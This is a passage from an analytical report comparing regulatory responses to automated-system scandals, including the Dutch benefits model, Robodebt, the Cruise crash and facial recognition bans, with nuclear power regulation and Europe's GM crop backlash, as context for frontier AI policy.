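Congress was worried about computerized record-keeping while Lighthill was arguing that machines could not think. Government agencies moved their files onto computers in the 1960s, and researchers proposed a National Data Center to combine federal records for statistical work, but a public outcry stopped it. A special House subcommittee on privacy began examining the proposal and other federal record-keeping soon after its creation in late 1964.

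*Privacy Act of 1974* (1974), the House Committee on Government Operations' report on its bill, gives two linked reasons for acting. "Sophisticated automated systems" were letting agencies share personal data faster, and recent disclosures had shown officials abusing their power through illegal wiretaps, secret dossiers and misuse of tax records. In 1973, for example, President Nixon issued an order letting the Agriculture Department inspect the tax returns of some 3 million people with farming operations to compile mailing lists for surveys. His administration withdrew the order the next year.

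The House bill let people see and correct the records that federal agencies kept on them. It required agencies to get written consent before sharing someone's data for a non-routine purpose, and to publish a description of every system of personal records so that none could be secret. The bill exempted the Central Intelligence Agency and criminal justice files from most of these rules. Congress passed the act at the end of 1974, about ten years after the subcommittee was created.

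History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* disputes journalists' frequent description of the Privacy Act as a response to Watergate. The objection has some merit, since the hearings and the worries about computers began years before Nixon's downfall. The scandal probably still helped with timing, much as the elixir deaths did with the drug law of 1938. The sponsors were strikingly focused on future harms. Senator Sam Ervin wanted Congress to act before new systems could "produce widespread abuses".

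People objected both to the harm the databases were doing and to what they were capable of. No one in Congress was complaining that they were slow or oversold. Of all the cases here, this one most resembles the present argument for frontier safety rules. The Privacy Act of 1974 is still law after more than fifty years, and in 2025 states and organizations relied on it in court to challenge the Trump administration's transfers of data between agencies. Congress left private companies out of the act, partly because some senators thought a government commission that investigated a company's data would itself threaten liberty.

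### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, when politicians were demanding a crackdown on benefit fraud, it began using a model that gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. The model was trained on past applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

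Officials who suspected fraud could stop a family's payments and demand back everything it had received for the year, sometimes over a missing signature. This harmed tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families. Some owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes. The software was only part of the cause. The tax authority also read the law as requiring full repayment, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019.

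The national ombudsman criticized the authority's conduct in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament kept investigating. A parliamentary committee held public hearings and concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. Two months later his party came first in the general election, so even a scandal of this size did not dominate how people voted.

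In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority used existing law to fine the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The government opened a public register of agencies' algorithms in December 2022, and in 2023 it set up a unit within the data protection authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. Both remained in place after that government left office. They cover far more than childcare, but the register mainly discloses what agencies are doing and does not forbid any of it. Campaigners also cited the childcare scandal in support of the EU's AI Act, which treats software that decides who gets public benefits as high-risk, although lawmakers have since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

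### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's government promised that matching welfare records against tax records would save more than A$1 billion. The program, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Welfare recipients had to report their income every two weeks, but the tax office held only annual totals, so the software spread each total evenly over the year.

For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. The software would average that income over all 26 fortnights, treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which they had truthfully reported no income, and calculate a debt. The recipient then had to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years before.

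The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry.

Complaints about Robodebt filled the news from December 2016, but the government defended the program through an ombudsman's investigation and a Senate inquiry. It stopped calculating debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The government then repaid what it had collected and settled a class action. A royal commission came only after Labor, in opposition throughout, won the 2022 election. The commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

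Australia's Robodebt commission recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions by government and a body to audit them. Officials were still consulting on the framework in early 2025. Parliament restored a council that advises on administrative law, which an earlier government had stopped funding. In December 2024 it also amended privacy law so that agencies and many companies must disclose when they use personal data in automated decisions with significant effects. That duty begins on December 10, 2026, ten years after the first outcry. The response may have been slow partly because Robodebt broke existing laws, so refunds and compensation seemed the obvious remedy.

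### The Cruise robotaxi crash

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, told investors in 2021 that it could earn $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, and in 2023 it said in newspaper advertisements that humans are terrible drivers. That August a state regulator let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still struck her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and followed its programming to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

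California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by at first showing officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found in January 2024 that Cruise employees had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

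The department could shut down one of the industry's leading companies in three weeks because state law already required driverless cars to have a permit. California had passed that law in 2012, before any robotaxi hurt anyone, and the industry had welcomed it. Google was developing driverless cars and wanted clear legal permission to use them, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the law at its headquarters.

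New legislation was slower and had little to do with the crash. A California law of September 2024, which took effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and requires companies to move their cars out of an area when emergency services tell them to. Firefighters had complained about robotaxis getting in their way before the October 2023 crash. The law does not address how a car should behave after hitting someone. Also in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The bill was backed by the Teamsters union, and its main supporters were worried about jobs. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill ten days before the crash, and the crash did not change the outcome.

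The suspension applied to Cruise alone. Waymo, its main competitor, kept its permits and expanded.

### Facial recognition bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. By 2021 more than a dozen cities had similar bans, including Boston, Portland and Minneapolis. Campaigners made two arguments that do not fit together perfectly: that the technology made too many mistakes, especially with women and people with dark skin, and that a system which recognized everyone correctly would let the police follow anyone anywhere. San Francisco acted a year before the public learned of Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, so it was trying to prevent harm rather than reacting to a known victim.

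Some of the bans were later relaxed. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, but in July 2022, as the murder rate rose steeply, its council allowed police to request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes. Virginia's legislature effectively banned the technology for local police in 2021 and let them use it again a year later, on condition that the software score at least 98 percent in a federal accuracy test. That condition addresses the objection that the software makes mistakes, but not the objection to surveillance, which gets stronger as the software improves. A rule justified by a product's failings becomes harder to defend when the product improves.

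San Francisco and Boston have kept their bans on facial recognition, but such bans do not always stop police from using it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco also had to amend its ordinance within months because a strict reading covered the face-unlock feature on city employees' iPhones.

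### What the comparison can show

Some responses came much faster than others. The times below are measured from when each problem first drew wide official or public attention.

| Case | Time to the main responses | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government data banks | About 10 years to the Privacy Act | Federal agencies only | Still law; courts are hearing disputes over compliance |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 3 years to the hearings' report, 5 to the register | Algorithms across government, mainly disclosure | Survived a change of government |
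| Robodebt | About 3 years to end the practice, 8 to pass a disclosure law | Agencies and many companies | Disclosure duty starts in December 2026 |
| Cruise | 22 days to the suspension, 1 year to a new law | Suspension: one company; law: all driverless cars in the state | Cruise has closed its robotaxi business; the law took effect in July 2026 |

The government's role explains the order better than the number of victims does. Cruise's car dragged one person, but California had an agency that could withdraw the company's permit and had no stake in defending the product. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but in Australia, as in the Netherlands, the government itself ran the system, and courts, journalists or the opposition had to force it to admit fault. Four cases cannot settle this, and they differ in almost every other respect, from the legal system to the software.

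These cases are also famous because they had political consequences. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan ran an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later changed its unemployment law and paid a $20 million settlement, but the political consequences were much smaller than in the Netherlands.

The AI winters don't prove that under-delivery never leads to regulation, though, because the public had almost no part in them. Hardly anyone used an AI product in 1973 or 1988, let alone relied on one, so there was no way to learn from them how voters behave when a product they use lets them down.

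The AI winters are more useful as evidence of how officials treat forecasts from a field that has been wrong before. Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that machines might match human intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000. He answered that it was wise to compare past predictions with performance, and he counted such letters among the reasons to doubt the field. His skepticism about the dates was justified, but Leicht expects officials to react the same way after a bubble.

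## How did disappointment and accidents change the regulation of nuclear power?

Nuclear power disappointed Americans during the 1970s because it cost far more than its promoters had said it would, and because it frightened people. Unlike the AI of that decade, it directly affected the public, since households paid for the plants through their electricity bills and some could see the cooling towers from home. Utilities began to abandon nuclear projects several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, so it is partly possible to separate the effect of disappointment over cost on regulation from the effect of fear.

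### The promise of cheap power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), said that nuclear energy could provide electricity "too cheap to meter". *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, calls the remark a flight of fancy. The AEC and the industry knew that reactors needed heavy investment, and a management conference in 1957 concluded that quick profits were at least a decade away. By the late 1960s, however, many utilities believed that a nuclear plant would be the cheapest new way to generate electricity around the clock.

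Utilities had also assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing fast. In 1974 it fell, as customers reacted to higher bills and officials pleaded with them to save energy. Inflation also made it hard for utilities to raise money. By the end of that September, they had deferred 70 reactors already on order and cancelled nine, according to Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Davis, who writes for the American Nuclear Society, concludes that the American nuclear build-out ended because of what happened in 1974, not because of Three Mile Island.

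The AEC blamed rising costs on changing rules and licensing delays, but also on late equipment, a shortage of skilled workers, falling productivity and inflation. It noted that large coal plants had many of the same problems. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) reports that by the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them.

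Officials rarely responded to this under-delivery with safety rules. To get plants built faster, the AEC cut construction permit reviews to 19 months and promoted standard designs, partly because the government wanted to depend less on foreign oil. State utility commissions, which set electricity prices, had to decide who would pay for the abandoned plants. They usually charged most of the cost to customers and taxpayers rather than the utilities' investors.

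### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The pressure for stricter safety rules came from people who distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress had told the agency both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from it, while it continued to build nuclear weapons. Its commissioners worried openly about regulating too much. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" might end the technology before it got started. The following year a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, and the AEC granted a construction permit even though its panel of outside safety experts had reservations. Walker and Wellock write that the AEC's preference for its military and promotional work gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator.

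*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes how the "triangle" of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a friendly congressional committee broke down. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that the AEC had to assess the environmental effects of each reactor itself rather than rely on the utility's report. In 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC began hearings on the systems that cool a reactor's core in an emergency. The hearings lasted about eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony, along with accusations that the AEC had intimidated staff who doubted the systems would work.

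Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975, and gave research and development to another agency. In 1977 it also abolished the friendly Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. These changes came before any American nuclear plant had a famous accident. Congress split up the AEC in the same year as the wave of deferrals, but the argument for doing so was about a conflict of interest and didn't depend on reactors being a poor investment.

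Licensing became much slower after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Reactors that received an operating license before the ruling had waited 21 months on average, while those whose owners applied afterward waited 82. To test whether the extra scrutiny had made reactors safer, Benson counted the reports that operators must send the NRC about events such as safety system failures and unexpected shutdowns, covering 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. He compared reactors of similar age in the same year and adjusted for their size, their builders' experience and the politics of their state. A 1 percent longer review for an operating license was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reports a month.

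Reviews had become 3.9 times as long. Under Benson's estimate, that increase reduces the expected number of reports by 42 percent, since 3.9^−0.4 is about 0.58.

Benson's result is some evidence that scrutiny had the effect its advocates wanted, but he does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement, because he had no natural or controlled experiment to test it. Most of the reports concern minor events, so they are weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown. He also measured the length of reviews, which had been growing since before the AEC was abolished, so his result cannot isolate what the new agency achieved.

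Benson found no link between safety and other kinds of scrutiny: the time spent reviewing a construction permit, the number of documents that state governments filed in licensing cases, or the number of times a utility had to amend its safety analysis. More state filings and amendments were associated with longer waits for an operating license. An earlier study by Linda Cohen, which Benson summarizes, found that hearings took about 11 months longer when opponents raised the risk of accidents, although officials rejected or set aside most substantive objections. Cohen attributed the delays mainly to regulators' own doubts about whether reactors were safe.

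### What the polls found after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes melted part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The plant released some radioactive steam but apparently harmed no one's health. A review in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, covered more than forty surveys of Americans' views on nuclear power from about the first nine months after the accident. The polling firm Harris had been asking for years whether people favored or opposed building more nuclear power plants in the United States.

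| Time of the Harris poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support recovered as the accident dropped out of the news, then fell again around the time a presidential commission published its findings in late October. Judged by April polling alone, the accident appeared to have wiped out support for nuclear power, but by August its effect appeared to have nearly passed. After nine months, the accident had reduced nuclear power's lead by about half.

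Views about safety moved even less. The share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only 2 points higher a week after the accident than in October 1978. The review suggests that many people had already made up their minds. In the October survey, Harris had found for the first time that a strong majority, 56 to 35 percent, opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community, and the figure hardly changed after the accident. The accident was also ambiguous, because supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

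Across twelve poll questions that linked new plants to some statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. When pollsters proposed a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were resolved, 67 to 75 percent approved. When they asked about the government licensing more plants while insisting on better safety standards, only 21 to 26 percent disapproved.

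Someone could consistently give both of the popular answers, by wanting no new plants until they were safe and being happy to have them afterward, so the answers don't prove that people had no real opinions. Only 15 to 20 percent wanted to close every plant for good. For most of the rest, support seems to have depended on whether somebody competent was making the plants safe, which a choice between "favor" and "oppose" cannot capture. An advocate could still pick whichever wording suited them and report a large majority for either side.

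A separate article in Resources reports that opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, changed very little in West Germany and Japan, and if anything fell in France, even though 76 percent of people there had called the accident serious or catastrophic.

### The decline of the 1980s

American opinion did turn against nuclear power in the following years. According to Gallup, the share of people willing to have a plant within five miles of their area fell from 42 percent in 1976 to 23 percent in 1986. Those years include Three Mile Island and the much worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, but also the shift that Harris detected before either accident, so the figures don't show how much of the drop the accidents caused.

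Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who analyzed 26 years of polls, had another explanation. In his data, opinion was fairly evenly divided after Three Mile Island, and opposition grew strongly only in the early 1980s. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that he linked much of this change to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe and found that Chernobyl had little effect. If he was right, people's feelings about nuclear power depended partly on nuclear weapons. However, his evidence is only that the two changes happened at the same time, and the early 1980s also brought a stream of news about abandoned plants and rising bills.

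Later swings in public support for nuclear power seem to have had more to do with energy prices than with safety. Gallup measured a record high of 62 percent in 2010, when oil was expensive, and a record low of 44 percent in 2016, when it was cheap. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, a majority of Americans still said nuclear plants were safe.

### How regulators responded to the accident

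President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It found that the NRC and the industry had concentrated on equipment, adding backup upon backup, without recognizing that the people who ran it were also an important safety system. The commission called for fundamental changes, "above all" in the attitudes of the NRC.

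*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) reports that the agency then ordered utilities to redesign control rooms, modify cooling systems and train their operators better. It began surprise inspections and kept some plants it considered unsafe closed for years. It issued about one fine for every ten plants in 1979, nearly one for every two in 1980, and one for every plant by 1989. It also stopped issuing operating licenses for about ten months and began to require an approved evacuation plan before a new plant could start.

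John Ahearne, who became the NRC's acting chairman, said the accident had "formally and finally" broken the agency's ties to the promotion of nuclear power. By his account, abolishing the AEC had not been enough, because the agency's staff and habits survived the reorganization and changed only because of the accident.

The NRC could do most of this with powers it already had, much as California's motor vehicle department could suspend Cruise. Three Mile Island changed the NRC's behavior far more than it changed statutes, which may be why the accident seems less important in studies that focus mainly on what Congress did, such as Birkland's comparison of disasters.

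The industry also began to police itself. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants, accredited training and shared advice on good management. Every American utility with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction had joined by the end of 1980, and by 1985 the institute had more than 400 employees. Its work supplemented federal inspections. A utility that ignored its advice still had to answer to the NRC, unlike a company that breaks a voluntary pledge with no regulator behind it.

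Rust and Rothwell tried to estimate how all this affected operators. They modeled a plant manager who decides each month whether to run the reactor, shut it down for refueling or maintenance, or close it permanently. They assumed that managers tried to maximize profit over the life of the plant, and inferred the profits managers expected from the decisions they made. They then compared the years before the accident with 1984 to 1993, leaving out the transition between them.

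Utilities began planning to refuel every 18 months instead of every 12 because refueling was taking longer, partly because of the new inspections. If a plant closes for two months each time it refuels, switching from a 12-month to an 18-month cycle raises the maximum share of time it can run from 83 to 89 percent.

The plants did become more reliable. The average time between unplanned shutdowns rose from 26 days before the accident to 53 afterward, and emergency shutdowns fell from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. But unplanned shutdowns tended to last longer because operators spent more time investigating them. Rust and Rothwell caution that better technology and experience account for part of the improvement, and that the effect on the risk of a major accident is hard to measure because such accidents are so rare.

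They also estimated that existing plants lost over 90 percent of the profits they could expect from continuing to operate. Safety rules contributed to this loss by making plants more expensive to run, but state commissions, under pressure from angry customers, had also become much less willing to let utilities pass on their costs. During the 1980s the commissions refused to let utilities recover about $14 billion spent on nuclear plants, compared with $0.7 billion for other plants.

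### Did regulation kill nuclear power?

Many people in the industry complained of a "regulatory ratchet", meaning that the NRC kept adding requirements and never removed any. *Regulatory ratchet clicks, nukes are abandoned*, a 1982 trade journal article, looked at 11 planned plants subject to the rules that followed Three Mile Island. Utilities remained committed to only five of them, and the article attributed the cancellations mainly to prohibitive costs and financing problems that the new rules had created.

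The Energy Information Administration examined a much larger group, all 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts for about half of them. They cited difficulty raising money for 44, and for five of those it was the only reason. They said changing rules and licensing delays had contributed to 37 cancellations, but they did not name regulation as the sole cause of any, even though a utility with a failing project has a strong motive to blame the government.

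The reasons for cancelling a plant are hard to separate. A new rule that delays a plant by two years also adds two years of interest, so a utility might truthfully report a financial problem that regulation had made worse. The Energy Information Administration concluded that regulation alone was not enough to justify a cancellation, but that it could make a plant slow and expensive enough for other reasons to justify one.

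The rules that followed Three Mile Island cannot have caused the deferrals of 1974. But Benson's data indicate that regulation began to intensify around 1970, and in 1973 alone AEC staff issued 36 new guides to the design and construction of plants, though some explained existing rules. So regulation may well have contributed to the early failures. Most plausibly, falling demand and expensive borrowing ended the boom, regulation made plants more vulnerable to both, and the rules of the early 1980s ended some projects that were already in trouble.

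Terry Lodge, a lawyer who had fought nuclear plants in Ohio, said of his side, "We were gnats flying around the giant's head." He thought the industry had collapsed under its own weight.

The ratchet image is also not quite accurate, because by 1982 the NRC was already joining the Reagan administration's effort to streamline regulation, as the trade journal reported. Reviews of operating licenses became shorter during the 1980s, but this came too late to help an industry with no new orders. The rules were strictest when utilities had almost stopped planning new reactors, so the safety benefits went mostly to existing plants.

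### Germany's phase-out

American regulators made nuclear plants safer and more expensive, while opponents in Germany eventually got rid of them. There was little sign of this in the polls of 1979, when Three Mile Island had little effect on West German opinion. But Germany had a strong protest movement. The Green Party grew out of that movement and other campaigns, and entered the national parliament in 1983 and the national government in 1998. According to IEEE Spectrum, the growth of environmental parties clearly influenced nuclear policy across Western Europe.

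Germany's governing coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies in 2000 to retire each reactor after a fixed lifetime. A 2002 law put this into effect and banned new nuclear power plants. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government, which favored nuclear power, extended the lifetimes by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022.

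Germany's reactor safety commission reviewed the plants after Fukushima and did not call for their immediate closure. The government could have ordered better flood defenses or backup power and kept the plants running, as several other countries did, but it decided that the remaining risk was unacceptable however well anyone managed it. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy shortage.

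A phase-out thoroughly addresses the danger of an accident once the last reactor has closed, but it does little to reduce that danger before then. German reactors ran for more than twenty years after the first agreement to phase them out. A decision to abandon a technology is also not always final. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but a 1999 poll found that 82 percent favored keeping the country's plants running.

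Whether public fear produces safety rules or a ban depends a good deal on what organized opponents want and whether they can get into government. In the United States, most people told pollsters they would accept nuclear power with better safety standards, and regulators imposed them. In Germany, a party with the abolition of nuclear power among its founding aims held ministries and put a phase-out into law. Fukushima later gave a conservative government reason to return to that policy.

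### Loosening the rules to power AI

In the 2020s, American politicians of both parties again wanted more nuclear power. In 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by large majorities, cutting fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors and telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. That September, Constellation Energy announced plans to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years to match the electricity its data centers use.

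President Trump went much further in May 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to the agency's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*. He wants to quadruple the country's nuclear energy production, and ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) links this goal to surging electricity demand from AI and data centers. Public anger at data centers has focused on power bills and local construction, but their demand for electricity has also given the government a reason to relax nuclear safety rules.

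In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) as perhaps the agency's most consequential in a generation. The same month it proposed to rewrite its rules for environmental reviews, according to Patel's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* (2026). Those reviews were also the subject of the Calvert Cliffs case 55 years earlier. In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies support a license application with test data from military and Energy Department reactors. They must still prove that their own design meets the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

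In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues, to meet the order's deadlines. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the chairmen of the NRC and the committee defended the change as a better use of expertise. In 1956 the AEC overrode the same committee's reservations about the Lake Erie reactor. The nuclear regulator is again under orders to help the industry grow, though the NRC has not become a promotional agency like the AEC.

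The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. Since the 1970s, operators have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal maximum. For the public, that maximum is 100 millirem a year above background radiation, or about ten chest X-rays. The NRC's July proposal would keep the maximum but no longer require operators to reduce doses already under 25 millirem. Plants now aim to keep the dose from their wastewater to 3 millirem or less, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026).

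Supporters of the change have a fair complaint. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that operators had driven doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". The NRC calculates that even a dose of 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. Critics answer that the rule has kept current doses far below 25 millirem, and that doses may rise without it. Trump's order had also called the scientific model behind the rule flawed, but the NRC kept the model, saying that no alternative with enough support was ready.

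Even if the added risk is small, the change may do little to increase the supply of electricity. The NRC estimates that it would save the industry $9.53 million a year, while a single nuclear plant can cost more than $30 billion.

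## What did the backlashes against genetically modified food and gene therapy change?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have changed in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The first ones to reach Europe, in 1996, worked as their makers had promised farmers, and nobody showed that they had harmed anyone who ate them. European governments still stopped approving new ones within three years. Gene therapy, which treats disease by delivering genes into a patient's cells, had a worse record in the 1990s. It had cured almost nobody, and in 1999 it killed a teenager. American regulators then supervised trials more strictly but let the research continue.

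### Why Europe approved GM crops in 1996

The European Union (EU) had regulated genetically modified (GM) crops since 1990 under Directive 90/220. A company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one member state. If other states objected, a committee of national officials voted on the application, followed if necessary by the Council of national ministers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, favored approval because it believed Europe had to keep up with the United States and Japan in biotechnology. As Tiberghien and Papic (2006) explain in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, European governments had also endorsed the idea of "substantial equivalence", which implied that regulators should not treat GM crops more strictly than conventionally bred ones. In April 1996 the EU approved imports of an American soybean that survives the weedkiller Roundup.

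The next major crop, an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, caused much more trouble, as Von Homeyer describes in *The Revision of the Direction on the Deliberate Release*. When environment ministers considered the maize in June 1996, only France supported it, and Germany abstained. But the ministers could reject a Commission proposal only unanimously, so France's support was enough to prevent rejection. The Commission asked three scientific committees for advice, received favorable opinions and authorized the maize in December. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy soon banned it under an emergency clause in the directive. Even governments that supported biotechnology found it hard to defend a procedure that let the Commission overrule nearly all of them.

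### Mad cows, soybeans and supermarkets

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and the EU's scientific committees had long supported them. When EU committees declared the GM maize safe the same year, their opinion carried little weight, according to von Homeyer. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it had damaged trust in the officials who were vouching for the maize.

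The first American shipments of GM crops arrived that autumn. Exporters had mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones and refused to label them, so shoppers could not tell which of the many foods made with soy contained them. Shoppers also had little reason to want GM foods, because a crop that tolerates weedkiller or kills insects can save a farmer work and earn its maker money, but makes no noticeable difference to the person who eats it.

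A GM product with an obvious advantage did better. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes for less than ordinary paste. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans before the stores withdrew it in 1999.

The environmental group Greenpeace did the most to organize the opposition, but it almost did not campaign against GM crops. Arnaud Apoteker, who led its French campaign, had to argue with Greenpeace's leaders from 1993 to 1996 before he could start. They thought GM crops were too technical to interest the public and might even help the environment. The 1996 campaign emphasized consumers' right to choose, and its success surprised the leaders. Small farmers' unions and anti-globalization groups joined from 1998 and made GM crops a symbol of corporate power over food.

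Supermarkets gave way sooner than chemical companies because they could drop GM ingredients without writing off an investment in them. Three large Austrian retailers campaigned for GM-free stores, and Swedish retailers quickly gave in when campaigners called for a boycott. In Britain, the controversy peaked in early 1999 over Arpad Pusztai, a scientist who had lost his job after saying on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. By the time the Royal Society judged his study flawed that June, most major supermarkets had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand foods.

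The Commission's Eurobarometer surveys recorded the change in opinion. The table shows the percentage of people with an opinion who supported GM food.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 47 | 63 |
| France | 54 | 35 | 30 |
| Greece | 49 | 19 | 24 |
| Austria | 31 | 30 | 47 |

The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, about six months after the BSE announcement, and two-thirds of Britons with an opinion still supported GM food. So BSE does not seem to have turned them against it directly. Support fell over the next three years, when campaigners and newspapers gave people reasons to connect GM food with BSE. By 1999, 51 percent of the French had a negative opinion of what industry was doing with GM products and 25 percent had a positive one, according to survey data that Tiberghien and Papic cite. Europeans viewed consumer groups,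 doctors and environmentalists much more favorably.

### The moratorium of June 1999

National governments turned against GM crops one at a time. France, which had sponsored the Ciba-Geigy maize, refused in early 1997 to let its farmers grow it. A new French government reversed that decision in November but stopped authorizing GM crops that can breed with wild plants, such as rapeseed. About a fifth of Austrian voters signed a petition against GM crops. In late 1998 Britain and Denmark negotiated voluntary planting delays with the industry, and Greece banned a GM rapeseed.

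That December the Commission asked environment ministers about a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving new GM crops. The ministers did not support one and saw no legal basis for it. Greenpeace then lobbied the Greek environment minister to propose a moratorium, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Together they had 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent the qualified majority needed for an approval. Seven other governments issued a milder statement about precaution. Tony Blair's British government did not support the halt.

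The moratorium was "de facto" because no law authorized it, and the Commission had warned that it would breach the release directive. The Commission could still legally have approved crops without the ministers' support, as it had with the maize, but it feared the political backlash. During the halt, Spanish farmers kept growing GM maize, which was already legal, and a few new products, mostly oils from GM rapeseed and cotton, reached the food market under a separate law.

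### How a plan to loosen the rules made them stricter

While ministers argued over maize and soybeans, the EU was revising the release directive. The revision took eight years and produced nearly the opposite of what the officials who began it had wanted.

1. In 1993 the Commission announced the revision in a white paper on competitiveness, which argued that strict biotechnology rules put Europe at a disadvantage. Chemical and seed companies had already persuaded it to set up a committee under its most senior official, partly to rein in its own environment department. Consultations in 1994 and 1995 gave outsiders little real chance to discuss the plans.
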